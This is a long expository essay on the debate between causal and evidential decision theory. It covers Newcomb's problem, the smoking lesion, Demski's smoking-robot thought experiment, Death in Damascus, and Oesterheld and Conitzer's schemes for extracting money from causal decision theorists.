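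So far this restates Demski's observation that the theories agree for an agent that observes all the direct causes of its decision. Christiano adds the requirement that the diagram fit the agent's beliefs, and illustrates it with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky's manuscript *Timeless Decision Theory*. Two distant calculators compute the same product. Someone who knows every physical fact about both, but has not done the multiplication, still expects their displays to match. A diagram of physical causes implies that the displays are independent given those facts, so it does not fit this person's beliefs. Adding a node for the correct answer, with an arrow to each display, makes the diagram fit. Christiano calls this "logical" causality.

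The same repair applies to Newcomb's problem if the agent is unsure what its own program will output. The diagram then needs a node for that output, with arrows to the act and to the forecast. If the agent regards its decision as setting that node, cdt(one-box) becomes $990,000. If it instead supposes an intervention only on the movement of its hand, the new node is one more unobserved common cause, and cdt(one-box) is $108,000 again.

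Readers of the post raised two main objections. One was that statistics don't determine the direction of causation, since the chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C imply exactly the same independences. Christiano replied that the diagram also contains the agent's decision. If the decision influences A, the decision will be correlated with C in the first chain but not in the second. This answers the objection for the effects of the agent's own acts, but an agent may also need to know how other things affect one another. One reader gave the example of a prediction market that estimates how well a country will do if its government adopts a policy. Governments might adopt the policy mainly in good times, so a voter who took the estimate as a reason to support the policy could be making a mistake. An evidential reasoner can reply that the voter should condition on giving support rather than on the politicians'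 decision, but the market doesn't estimate how well the country will do given the voter's support.

The other objection was that Christiano had switched from CDT to a revised version of it. One reader compared this to writing "London" and "Paris" next to Berlin on a map. Christiano says that logical causality can lead to major departures from what CDT recommends, for example when an agent has an identical copy. So EDT agrees with a revised CDT whose causal arrows are drawn to match the agent's correlations, and a causalist can ask why such an arrow should count in favour of an act.

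### Price's dilemma

Price answers that no better kind of arrow is available. In *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) ask whether it is rational to do A for the sake of B because A causes B, or whether A counts as a cause of B because it is rational to do A for the sake of B. They call the first view objectivism and the second subjectivism.

Price and Liu's main example comes from the philosopher Michael Dummett. In 1954 he imagined finding, over several months, that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it, and that he can discover no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to go on saying "Click!", even though someone posted the letter the day before. Price and Liu add a charge of twopence for each "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem. Whatever the envelope contains, Dummett would be twopence better off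 keeping quiet.

In 1954 Dummett called the connection "quasi-causal", because he held that a cause cannot come later than its effect. Ten years later he was willing to speak of backwards causation. His view of what to do had not changed, but the new vocabulary reverses CDT's recommendation. CDT forbids paying for "Click!" if it merely quasi-causes the absence of a bill, but recommends paying if it causes the absence.

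A causalist must therefore say which description is correct. She could appeal to an independent test, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects. But then she must explain why a rational agent should respect that test when paying twopence so reliably goes with having no bill. Or she could say that causes are whatever it is rational to act on. CDT then cannot tell her whether to pay, because she has to know whether paying is rational before she can identify the causes. She needs some other account of rational action, and Price and Liu presume that the evidential account is the only one available.

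They recommend subjectivism and compare it with a common view of chance, as Price (2011) had done in an earlier draft. David Lewis held that chance is defined by its role in guiding belief. If an agent knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, it should normally be 50% confident of heads. But suppose a reliable crystal ball shows the coin landing tails. Neither Lewis nor the philosopher Ned Hall would then bet on heads at even odds, but Lewis would treat the case as an exception to the rule, while Hall would say that the rule still holds and that the chances are strange in this case.

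Subjectivists about causation have the same two options in Newcomb's problem. They can say that CDT has exceptions, where EDT takes precedence, or that taking one box causes the predictor to have filled the opaque box, so the theories agree. Price and Liu regard the difference as purely terminological, since both descriptions lead to one-boxing. They liken the two-boxer to someone who has seen the crystal ball and still bets on heads. Lewis, who favored two-boxing, did not extend his view of chance to causation.

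Price and Liu can hold this view without following every correlation. They describe an evidentialist who asks of each problem whether people who choose the "good news" act really do better. People who give up smoking to avoid cancer will have the harmful gene as often as comparable smokers, and will also miss the pleasure of smoking. So this evidentialist smokes. In Newcomb's problem, both sides agree that one-boxers end up richer, so she takes one box and adjusts her account of causes to fit.

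Schwarz answers the demand for an explanation by pointing out that causalists can base CDT on the thought that, to know whether a choice is right, we must consider what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. This requires no special view of causation. Price and Liu reply that what would have happened is also in dispute. When the two-boxer says that he would have got less by taking one box, the one-boxer can retort that the predictor would then have filled that box.

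A causalist can also avoid the disputed words by appealing to the friend who knows what is in the boxes and always signals "take both". Price and Liu could respond only that agents who follow her advice end up poorer, which was the original argument over Newcomb's problem. Their dilemma shows that causalists can't win by appealing to the meaning of "cause", but neither can evidentialists. On the subjectivist view, we can say that one-boxing causes the box to be full only if one-boxing is already rational, so the case for one-boxing has to rest on the greater wealth of one-boxers and not on the redefinition.

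### The collapse lemma

A more formal argument starts from CDT. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, calculated the value of an act from the probabilities of counterfactuals. They weighted each state s by P(a > s), where a > s means "if the agent did a, state s would obtain". EDT instead weights s by P(s | a).

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that an agent should use P(a > s | a), the probability it will give to the counterfactual after acting. In his example, Mary would like to shoot a dictator, but only if she will hit him. She is fairly confident of her aim and doubts that she will shoot. She also believes that a certain brain lesion gives people murderous tendencies and makes them shoot badly. Under CDT, she should shoot, because she now expects to hit him. But if she shoots, she will conclude that she probably has the lesion and will miss. Egan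 thought she should take this into account when deciding.

Gibbard and Harper had already proved that P(a > s | a) is the same as P(s | a). The proof has two premises about counterfactuals:

- Modus ponens: if a > s is true and the agent does a, then s is true.
- Conditional excluded middle: either a > s or a > not-s is true.

Suppose the agent does a. If a > s is true, s follows by modus ponens. Conversely, if s is true, a > not-s must be false, since it would imply not-s. By conditional excluded middle, a > s is then true. So whenever the agent does a, the counterfactual is true exactly when s is, and

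P(a > s | a) = P((a > s) and a) / P(a) = P(s and a) / P(a) = P(s | a).

Egan had hoped for a theory on which Mary should not shoot but an agent in Newcomb's problem should still take both boxes. With the weights he proposed, however, the theory is EDT.

Conditional excluded middle is controversial. If nobody tosses a fair coin, it seems wrong to insist that either "it would have landed heads" or "it would have landed tails" is true. Lewis thought this objection decisive. But Fusco notes that the proof needs only a weaker principle, that no other situation is as similar to the actual one as the actual one itself. She also proves the lemma for Lewis's own version of CDT, which uses counterfactuals about chances, such as "if I tossed the coin, the chance of heads would be 50%". The coin example doesn't undermine that version, because if an act would produce one set of chances, it wouldn't produce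 any other.

The lemma doesn't show that P(a > s) itself equals P(s | a), so Gibbard and Harper's CDT survives unless the agent has to condition on the act. The earlier Newcomb example shows what the conditioning does:

| Beliefs used to evaluate the acts | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's present beliefs (Gibbard and Harper) | $108,000 | $109,000 |
| For each act, the beliefs the agent would have after that act (Egan) | $990,000 | $11,000 |
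| For both acts, the beliefs it would have after one-boxing | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| For both acts, the beliefs it would have after two-boxing | $10,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxing looks better than two-boxing only when the agent evaluates the two acts with different beliefs about the same box. Fusco suggests that causalists could therefore dismiss Egan's appeal to future beliefs as the old evidential argument in a new form. She prefers to reply that learning may not change beliefs about counterfactuals by conditioning. She compares counterfactuals with sentences containing "might". Someone who accepts that it might rain should give rain a probability above zero, but an agent that treats such sentences as ordinary propositions and conditions on them cannot always follow that rule.

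The result also depends on how the agent interprets counterfactuals. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) reports that Terence Horgan argued in 1981 for a "backtracking" reading, on which the forecast would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. P(one-box > full) is then about 0.99 without any conditioning, and Gibbard and Harper's formula recommends one box. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, likewise argues that Gibbard and Harper's theory agrees with EDT on a plausible interpretation. Causalists reply that they never meant "would" in this sense.

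### Mohajeri's reduction

Dorothy Edgington proposed another compromise in 2011, which weights each consequence C of an act by the probability, given the act, that the act brings C about. Mohajeri (2024) argues in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory* that this theory always assigns acts the same values as EDT does.

Mohajeri begins with a woman who thinks she has a 60% chance of cancer if she smokes and a 20% chance if she quits. For a smoker, a short life is worth 1 and a long life 11; for a quitter, the values are 0 and 10. The correlation is due entirely to a gene that causes cancer and encourages smoking. Edgington concluded that her theory recommends smoking, because smoking doesn't shorten life. But the consequence is a short life with the pleasure of smoking, and smoking does cause the pleasure. Mohajeri therefore counts smoking as a causal influence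 on the consequence as a whole. Short and long lives then get weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for smoking and 0.2 and 0.8 for quitting, so smoking is worth 5 and quitting 8, as in EDT.

The general argument has three premises:

- If an act causes a consequence and the agent performs the act, the consequence occurs.
- If an act causes one component of a consequence, and the whole consequence occurs, the act has causally influenced the whole.
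- Describing the consequences in more detail doesn't change an act's value.

The first premise implies that the causal weight on a consequence can't exceed its conditional probability. The third implies that every consequence can be described in enough detail to include something the act causes, such as the pleasure of smoking or its absence. The second premise then implies that the causal weight is at least as large as the conditional probability, so the two are equal. The argument doesn't cover acts that may have no influence on the world.

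Mohajeri's second argument needs only the first premise. The conditional probabilities of the consequences add up to 1. If any causal weight were smaller than the matching probability, the causal weights would add up to less than 1, and the causal expectation would not be a weighted average.

A causalist could reject the second premise, since that smoking causes the pleasure in "a short life with pleasure" seems a poor reason to say it brought about the short life. A causalist can also accept the whole reduction, because it concerns only Edgington's theory. The weights in the usual causal expectation already add up to 1. If the woman thinks she is equally likely to smoke or quit, her overall chance of cancer is 40%, which gives a causal expectation of 7 for smoking and 6 for quitting. Mohajeri agrees that the woman should smoke, and he presents the reduction as a defect of Edgington's theory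 rather than as support for EDT.

### Which theory absorbs the other

Under the tickle defence and Demski's theorem about mixed strategies, EDT's answer changes to match CDT's, so both theories recommend taking two boxes against a weak predictor. Under Christiano's and Price's arguments, CDT's answer changes instead, because an act counts as influencing whatever it is evidence for. Both theories then recommend taking one box as long as doing so is good enough evidence that the box is full.

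An agent could accept both lines of argument. Reducing causal expectations to conditional ones doesn't settle what the conditional expectations are, which depends on how much the agent knows about itself. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) uses only conditional expectations, yet proves that an agent should prefer two boxes if it expects the predictor to have the same prior beliefs and data as itself. But in the paper's model, with the usual prizes, an agent that thinks it is equally likely to take one box or two should prefer one box if the predictor's additional data would typically shift its forecast by more than about 1.6 percentage points.

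The two lines of argument therefore conflict only where the act remains evidence after the agent has learned all it can about itself. In those cases, a follower of Christiano or Price would revise the causal expectations to match the conditional ones, while a causalist would keep them and accept that the theories disagree.

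## Agents that cannot observe their own motives

Many agents never fully know their own motives, so their acts remain evidence about what those motives are. People are often unsure what they want or how strongly they want it, and they find out partly by watching what they do. Lewis objected to the tickle defence because he thought decision theory should advise these agents too. His objection has force because they are the ones who get conflicting advice from causal and evidential decision theory and need to know which is right.

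In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), Demski sets out a strong case for CDT, without necessarily endorsing it. On this argument, an imperfect agent can't condition on every input to its decision, so EDT mistakes some correlations between the agent's act and the world for reasons to act. CDT corrects this error by ignoring the correlations that would disappear if the agent knew those inputs.

Demski thinks the classic smoking lesion can't test this argument because the story is inconsistent. In the story, people with the lesion smoke more often. But if the people in it follow EDT, they don't smoke whether or not they have the lesion, so the correlation disappears. He needed a hidden condition that would still influence agents that follow EDT.

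### The smoking robots

Suppose there are two types of robot, in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10. Indifferent robots value it at −1, because cigarettes cost money. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. A hunter uses a list of serial numbers to destroy every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and leaves the indifferent robots alone. The robots know all this, but they can't see the list.

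Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that makes its decisions. The decision module calculates the value of each act from those beliefs and the robot's utility function. The belief module does not contain the utility function and has no access to the calculation. A robot therefore acts on its desires without knowing what they are and can learn which type it is only from its acts, so the tickle defence fails.

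Suppose the robots follow EDT and smoke with a small probability epsilon as exploration. Indifferent robots have no reason to smoke more than that. If smoke-lovers also smoked only at the rate epsilon, smoking would be no evidence of a robot's type. A smoke-lover would then value smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and refraining at −50, so it would start to smoke. But if smoke-lovers smoked whenever they could, smoking would almost prove that a robot was on the list. The value of smoking would fall to about −90, while refraining would be worth nearly 0, so the smoke-lovers would stop.

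They settle where the two acts have equal conditional expectations, which happens when they smoke at the rate 1.5 × epsilon. The probability that a robot is a smoke-lover, given that it smokes, is then 1.5/(1.5 + 1), or 60%. For a smoke-lover, smoking is worth 10 − 60 = −50. Refraining tells a robot almost nothing when epsilon is small, so it is also worth about −50. (Demski supposes that slight noise in the robots' calculations produces the required mixture of acts.)

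| Robot | edt(smoke) | edt(refrain) | cdt(smoke) | cdt(refrain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | −50 | −50 | −40 | −50 |
| Indifferent | −61 | −50 | −51 | −50 |

A smoke-lover that follows CDT uses the same 50% chance of destruction for both acts, so it smokes whenever it is not exploring. With epsilon at 0.02, smoke-lovers that follow CDT average −90.2 and those that follow EDT average −99.7. The hunter treats followers of both theories alike, but smoke-lovers that follow EDT miss nearly all the pleasure they could have had. Evidential theorists argue from the fact that one-boxers end up richer, but the same kind of comparison favors CDT here.

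The result doesn't depend on equal numbers. A reader of the post worked out the general case, in which a fraction n of the robots are smoke-lovers. If n is below 0.9, the smoke-lovers smoke at epsilon multiplied by

1 + 1/(9n − 10n²),

which gives 1.5 when n is 1/2 and 2.25 when n is 1/10. If n is above 0.9, they smoke with probability 10 − 9/n, however small epsilon is. That is about 53% of the time when 95% of the robots are smoke-lovers, and 91% of the time when 99% are.

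The second formula also describes robots with limited introspection. Suppose the belief module receives a faint signal that comes from a love of smoking 95% of the time. The robots that receive it are equivalent to a population with n = 0.95, so the smoke-lovers among them smoke about half the time. As the signal becomes more reliable, EDT's recommendation approaches CDT's. But with these payoffs, a robot must be more than 90% sure that it loves smoking before EDT recommends smoking appreciably more often than exploration requires. The pleasure of smoking is only a tenth as large as the loss from being destroyed, so even evidence that destruction is slightly more likely outweighs it.

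Demski says that choosing a policy in advance doesn't help the robots either, because they have no earlier and more ignorant standpoint from which the problem would look different. A reader suggested that each robot could replace itself with a CDT program able to consult the robot's real utility function. Demski replied that an indifferent robot would refuse. It doesn't know that it is indifferent, so it would refuse to avoid the risk of building a successor that smokes. It would rather write a dislike of smoking into the successor, but that choice would be evidence about its own motives, which would bring back the original problem.

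### A version in which the causal robot does worse

Another reader kept the two types, the hunter and the modules but changed the payoffs. In this version the robots don't mind being destroyed. Smoking still gives a smoke-lover 10, but it later makes the robot ill, which is worth −100, unless the hunter destroys the robot first. A smoke-lover therefore values smoking at +10 if the hunter is coming and at −90 if he is not. An indifferent robot values smoking at −100. Refraining is worth 0 to both types.

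A smoke-lover that follows CDT thinks it has an even chance of being on the list. It values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and refrains. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that an indifferent robot would never choose to smoke. If it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover, so the hunter will destroy it before it falls ill. It values smoking at about 10, smokes, and gets 10. The smoke-lover that follows CDT gets 0, even though it used the correct causal structure.

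The EDT robot may not succeed if the robots explore as they did in Demski's version. Smoking has a positive conditional expectation only if more than 90% of the robots that smoke are smoke-lovers, so smoke-lovers must smoke more than nine times as often as indifferent robots. If both types begin by smoking only as exploration, a robot that smokes is equally likely to be either type. EDT then also values smoking at −40, and the smoke-lovers never start smoking by choice. So EDT can settle on either act in this version. It beats CDT if it settles on smoking and ties with it otherwise.

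A third reader thought the CDT robot was right to refrain, and retold the problem without robots. In a kingdom, some people are good and some are evil, and nobody knows which they are. A magical sword leads a good person to heroic deeds, worth 10 to her, but afflicts an evil person with lifelong itching, a loss of 100. A good person who is unsure of her own character values taking the sword at +10 if she is good and −90 if she is evil, which are the smoke-lover's payoffs. If she thinks she may well be evil, it seems clear that she should not take the sword.

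The same reader admits that a real person might notice a warm feeling when she imagines wielding the sword safely, and infer that she is good. The problem excludes this evidence, as does the robots' design. If she had it, taking the sword would be the right choice under both theories.

CDT's caution still has a drawback, even though the story makes it look sensible. If good people take the sword and evil people don't, then a good person who infers from taking it that she is good is correct. But she has no reason to take the sword until she infers that she is good, which she can't do until she is going to take it.

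### Attempts to repair both theories

The reader who changed the payoffs located the fault in the calculation. A smoke-lover works out how likely it is to be indifferent, and then uses a smoke-lover's utilities even for the case in which it is indifferent. The probabilities ignore its real desires while the utilities depend on them. For consistency, the robot should use each type's utilities in the case where it belongs to that type:

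E(U | A=a) = P(lover | A=a) × E(U_lover | A=a, lover) + P(indifferent | A=a) × E(U_indifferent | A=a, indifferent).

Both types then perform the same calculation and choose alike, so the act is no longer evidence of the robot's type, and EDT and CDT agree. In the original version, smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and refraining is worth −50, so every robot smokes. In the changed version, smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45 and refraining is worth 0, so none does. Some robots end up worse off because they no longer use the only information their decision modules had. Indifferent robots buy cigarettes they don't want in the original version, and smoke-lovers miss a safe pleasure in the changed one.

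Demski called the changed version an "excellent example" and looked for a rule that would use the evidence in an act without treating the act as a means of changing the agent's type. For a choice between two acts, a and b, he proposed

Gain(a) = E(U | A=a) − E(U | A=a, do(A=b)).

The agent first updates on the news that it does a. Keeping those beliefs, it then calculates how much worse off it would be if an intervention made it do b instead. This difference is the gain from a. The agent calculates the gain from b in the same way and picks the act with the larger gain. In the original version, a smoke-lover's gain is +10 for smoking and −10 for refraining, because the chance of destruction is the same in both terms of each subtraction and cancels out. A smoke-lover that follows this rule therefore smokes.

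The rule fails in the changed version. If smoking proves that the robot is a smoke-lover, the gain from smoking is 10. Let r be the probability that it is a smoke-lover given that it refrains. The gain from refraining is then

0 − [10r − 90(1 − r)] = 90 − 100r.

If the two types are equally common and smoke-lovers smoke at least as often as the others, r is at most 0.5, and the gain from refraining is at least 40. So the rule, like CDT, tells the smoke-lover to refrain. Demski had put this gain at 0, and when the reader corrected him, he conceded that the rule achieved less than he had thought.

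He also compared it with Jeffrey's requirement that a choice be ratifiable, which does somewhat better. In the original version, only smoking is ratifiable for a smoke-lover, since smoking is 10 better than refraining whatever the robot believes about its type. In the changed version, both acts are ratifiable. A smoke-lover that has decided to smoke knows its type and still prefers to smoke. One that has decided to refrain still thinks it may be indifferent to smoking, so it considers smoking too dangerous. The requirement permits the better act in both versions but doesn't lead the robot to choose it.

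### Bad design or bad theory

One response is to attribute the disagreement to the robots' design, which Demski himself describes as bad. The flaw is easy to fix by including a smoke-lover's utility function in its belief module. Both theories then assign −90 to smoking and −100 to refraining. Demski hoped to find an example that didn't depend on an obvious flaw, but had none.

A reader tried to supply one. An agent is considering a mission that is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The agent thinks success is 50% likely, but it can give up 10 to run a computation that will move this probability to 1% or 99%. Running the computation and attempting the mission only if the probability rises to 99% is worth 34.5 on average, while attempting it without the computation is worth −450. According to the reader, EDT would sometimes skip the computation, because an agent that usually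 computes first will usually have seen a good result if it attempts the mission, so attempting it would be evidence of a 99% chance of success.

Demski answered that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including that it hasn't yet run the computation. When the agent had tried without computing, it had done badly. The reader accepted that the example had confused acting with computing, but thought it still gave a rough idea of how badly designed an agent must be before the theories disagree.

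This defence works for an engineer who can choose what a machine knows about itself, but less well for people, who can't install a record of their own desires. Demski thinks his robots are not a particularly bad model of one aspect of human ignorance about our values, or an unrealistic extrapolation of the AI systems of 2017. The robots' total lack of introspection is extreme, but the formula for the 95% case shows that partial ignorance is enough when the stakes are uneven. Huttegger's condition that an agent be fully effective excludes such agents without settling what they should do.

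Others blame EDT. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news, but they deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, since some rivals of EDT also recommend taking one box. The robots are a better example of managing the news. A smoke-lover that refrains from smoking gives up something it wants only to avoid bad news about itself, and does nothing about the hunter.

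Demski had wondered whether one could prove that CDT outperforms EDT whenever an agent can't condition on all the inputs to its decision. The changed version shows that one can't, because the agent is just as ignorant there and CDT may do worse. In both versions, a smoke-lover that smokes ends up 10 better off than one that refrains. EDT keeps it from smoking in the original by treating evidence as if it were influence, while CDT keeps it from smoking in the changed version by ignoring accurate evidence. Self-ignorance therefore keeps the two theories from agreeing, but it doesn't show that either is right.

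DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, argues that a strong feeling that one should smoke in the smoking lesion is not itself a reason to smoke. To judge that an act is right is to claim that there are reasons for it, so those reasons, not the feeling, have to justify the act. The reason for smoking seems to be that one shouldn't choose an act just because it would be good news. But DiGiovanni feels just as strongly that one should cooperate with an exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma, and the obvious reason for that, that the copy is logically guaranteed to do the same, sounds like choosing an act because it would be good news. Someone who tries to fit a theory to both feelings still needs to ask whether either reason is a good one.

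DiGiovanni considers the reply that such feelings may track good reasons that nobody has yet put into words, but he thinks they are weak evidence of such reasons in areas like decision theory, where people get little feedback on whether their feelings are reliable. The same caution applies to the sword case, which is persuasive because picking up the sword seems reckless. A reader who shares that impression still has to decide whether an agent may use its own choice as evidence about its character. DiGiovanni also doubts that payoffs can settle such disputes, because the theories differ on what it means to do better under uncertainty. For example, among the smoke-loving robots, those that smoke do better, but among all the robots that follow EDT, those that smoke do worse on average.

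### Leaving things alone

The robots differ from ideal agents because they can't observe a common cause of their acts and their fate. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that EDT has a defect even where no such cause exists. If so, evidential theorists can't remove the defect by conditioning on confounders (common causes that produce a misleading correlation), as the tickle defence in effect does.

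Suppose your computer usually works but sometimes freezes. You know nothing about repairs, and there is no repair shop nearby. You should leave the computer alone, because doing so won't affect the probability that it works, while tinkering will lower that probability. Vassend points out that people often decide this way without precise probabilities, and holds that a theory of rational choice should be able to represent their reasoning.

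His model has two components, each of which can be in either of two states. The system works when the states match, and the second component normally adjusts to the first. Suppose the first is equally likely to be in either state and the second matches it 90% of the time, so the system works with probability 0.9. Someone who tinkers by forcing the second component into a fixed state breaks its connection to the first, and the states then match only half the time. Both reasons are therefore true in CDT, because tinkering is an intervention that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, while leaving the system alone involves no intervention and keeps the probability at 0.9.

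Vassend translates them into evidential terms as follows:

P(works | leave alone) = P(works)

P(works | tinker) < P(works)

But P(works) is an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each act. If you are 80% likely to leave the system alone, P(works) is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Leaving the system alone raises this to 0.9, so the first statement is false. Conditioning on a further variable doesn't help, because the same averaging applies for each of its values. Vassend adds that you need not assign probabilities to your own acts. The argument only requires that some assignment would fit your other beliefs, and one must if those beliefs are coherent.

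The proof fails if the agent assigns probability 1 to leaving the system alone, because P(works) is then 0.9 and both statements are true. Vassend multiplies the inequality for each harmful act by the probability of that act, which makes the two sides equal when the probability is zero. He can't dismiss this case by saying that P(works | tinker) would be undefined, because he treats conditional probabilities as basic rather than as ratios. The contradiction therefore arises only if tinkering has positive probability, which is still the case for anyone seriously considering it and for every agent that explores.

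The more important limit is that both theories recommend leaving the computer alone in this example. Nothing influences both the act and the system, so the conditional and causal expectations are equal for each act. Vassend grants that an EDT agent can reach this answer if it accepts that leaving the computer alone raises the probability that the computer works. But if the computer has malfunctioned about once every three weeks, it seems natural to be 2/3 confident that it will work next week. Vassend objects that an EDT agent that might tinker can't take its overall confidence straight from the record in this way.

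An evidential theorist can reply that the record comes from weeks in which nobody tinkered, so it supports the figure EDT needs, a probability of 2/3 that the computer works given that you leave it alone. Your overall confidence should be lower if you might tinker, whichever theory you follow. The 0.9 in the causal version of the first statement describes the undisturbed system, so it isn't your overall confidence either. The two versions compare leaving the system alone against different baselines.

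Vassend regards a separate description of the undisturbed system as causal reasoning, which evidential theorists aren't entitled to use. If they could adopt any conditional probabilities they liked, he argues, they could set P(cancer | smoke) equal to P(cancer | do(smoke)), and the dispute would disappear. But anyone can measure how often a computer works when nobody touches it, without a theory of causes, so the computer's owner isn't choosing that probability arbitrarily. A smoke-loving robot can't make the same argument, because 60% of the robots that smoke really are smoke-lovers.

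## Choices in which causal decision theory loses money to a predictor

When told that one-boxers end up richer, two-boxers reply that the predictor had left their opaque box empty, so $1,000 was the most they could have got. That reply would not help an agent that could have kept its money but chose to hand some of it over. Critics of CDT have described several choices in which a causal agent does this. In each, the agent does badly if a predictor has foreseen its act, so it wants to do something unexpected.

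### A bet on escaping Death

The best-known choice of this kind is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper popularized in 1978. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon, 2025) retells a version in which a man survives only if he avoids the city written in Death's appointment book, which is never wrong. Unlike Tereza, he loses nothing by fleeing to Aleppo.

As with Tereza, whichever city the man leans towards comes to look more dangerous, so a causal agent that deliberates step by step, as Solomon recommends, ends up undecided. Because the man loses nothing by fleeing, he settles on exactly even odds between the two cities, and each then seems to offer a 50% chance of survival.

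In the Death in Damascus case, a man must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death will be waiting in whichever city his appointment book predicts the man will choose. If the man thinks he is equally likely to choose either city, causal decision theory gives him a one-half chance of survival in each. Evidential decision theory gives him no chance in either, because the book is never wrong. Both theories are then indifferent between the cities, but they disagree about how good the cities are. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) objects that the causal agent reasons as though Death could predict everything except this final decision.

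Demski showed how a bookmaker can use this disagreement to take money from the man. The bookmaker lets him add a side bet to whichever act he chooses. The bet costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. If he is a causal agent, he values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, because he buys it as part of the act, and he accepts. Right after he acts, before he learns anything else, the bookmaker offers him 0.5 if he promises to pay 3 should he survive. He is now sure that he will die, so he accepts this too. Together the two bets lose him 0.5 whether or not he survives.

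| | If he survives | If he dies |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +2 | −1 |
| Second bet | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Foreseeing the second bet doesn't help him. The bookmaker will offer it whether or not he buys the first, so the first bet still seems to add 0.5 when he chooses. An evidential agent would refuse the first bet, accept the second and gain 0.5.

The scheme works only if Death can foresee how the man's indecision will end. The man buys the first bet if he thinks his chance of survival is above 1/3, and accepts the second if he thinks it is below 1/6. If he chose his city with a coin that Death could not predict, he would still give himself a 50% chance of survival after acting, and would refuse the second bet. Demski took the loss to show that causal expectations should match conditional ones, and later gave a more general betting argument for this.

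### Two boxes for sale

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a scheme that needs only one choice and a moderately good predictor. A buyer can buy one of two boxes, B1 or B2, for $1, or buy neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, so she filled both if she expected him to decline. Both believe that her prediction is 75% likely to be right. The buyer is risk-neutral and cannot randomize his choice in a way that the seller can't predict.

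If the buyer purchases a box, it contains $3 only if the seller mispredicted his choice, which has a probability of 0.25. The box is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so at a price of $1 the seller gains an average of 25 cents. An EDT buyer declines because he expects to lose money if he buys.

A causal buyer instead asks how likely each box is to be full whatever he does. Let p1, p2 and p0 be his probabilities that the seller predicted B1, B2 and neither. Then

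P(money in B1) = p2 + p0

P(money in B2) = p1 + p0

Since p0, p1 and p2 add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p0, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. That box looks worth at least $1.50, so buying it seems to gain him at least 50 cents. For example, if p1 is 0.5, p2 is 0.4 and p0 is 0.1, B2 has a 60% chance of being full, and buying it seems to gain him 80 cents. Once he has bought it, he thinks it is 75% likely to be empty and regrets the purchase.

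The seller can still make money if she predicts which box he will buy with 51% accuracy instead of 75%, as long as she puts $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. One box still looks worth at least $1.01 to him, but the box he buys is worth about 99 cents on average. She also doesn't need to know more than he does about what is in the boxes, because an outside predictor could fill them and give them to her closed.

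### Paying to avoid the sale

Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice that makes the loss certain, because a causal theorist could object that an expected loss proves little when the two theories disagree about how to calculate expectations. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale of the boxes if the buyer pays her 20 cents. She does not try to predict whether he will pay, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

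On Monday, a causal buyer predicts his own choice on Tuesday as he would any other future event. He knows that he will buy a box and that it will probably be empty, so he expects to lose 25 cents and prefers to pay 20 cents instead. He loses the 20 cents for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

A simpler plan would be to sell the man the box and then let him return it for a small fee. But a buyer who expected to return the box might not buy it. Demski's scheme avoids this problem by offering him the second bet even if he refuses the first.

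The trouble comes from the choice on Tuesday. A buyer who followed EDT on Monday but knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the 20 cents.

### Looking for a stable choice

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz replies that Oesterheld and Conitzer have the wrong version of CDT in mind. He takes them to assume that the buyer uses the probabilities he had before he deliberated. In Schwarz's version, an act must have the highest causal expectation at the time of choice. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz suggests calling the other version "strawman CDT". Dmitri Gallow answered in a comment that there is an orthodox version with real defenders, including Armendt (2019) in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. As Gallow describes this version, an act is permissible at a given time if it has the highest expectation at that time. Schwarz accepted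 the description, provided that the relevant time is the time of choice.

But Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof works for any probabilities the buyer might have, including those he has at the end of deliberation. Whenever he consults them, at least one box looks better than declining. A causal theorist who also requires ratifiability has to rule out all three options:

| What the buyer is sure he will do | Value of B1 | Value of B2 | Value of declining |
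|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.25 | At least $1.25 | $0 |
| Buy B2 | At least $1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Decline | At least $1.25 | At least $1.25 | $0 |

Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end and has to guess which box he will buy, the buyer gains 50 cents on average. He then has no reason to pay on Monday, and does better than an EDT buyer who declines. But the seller would guess right only half the time, so this is no longer the scenario Oesterheld and Conitzer describe. An EDT buyer who could use the same unpredictable process would also expect to gain 50 cents by using it. Schwarz's reply works when the agent meets the assumptions of Demski's theorem about mixed strategies, and in that case the two theories agree.

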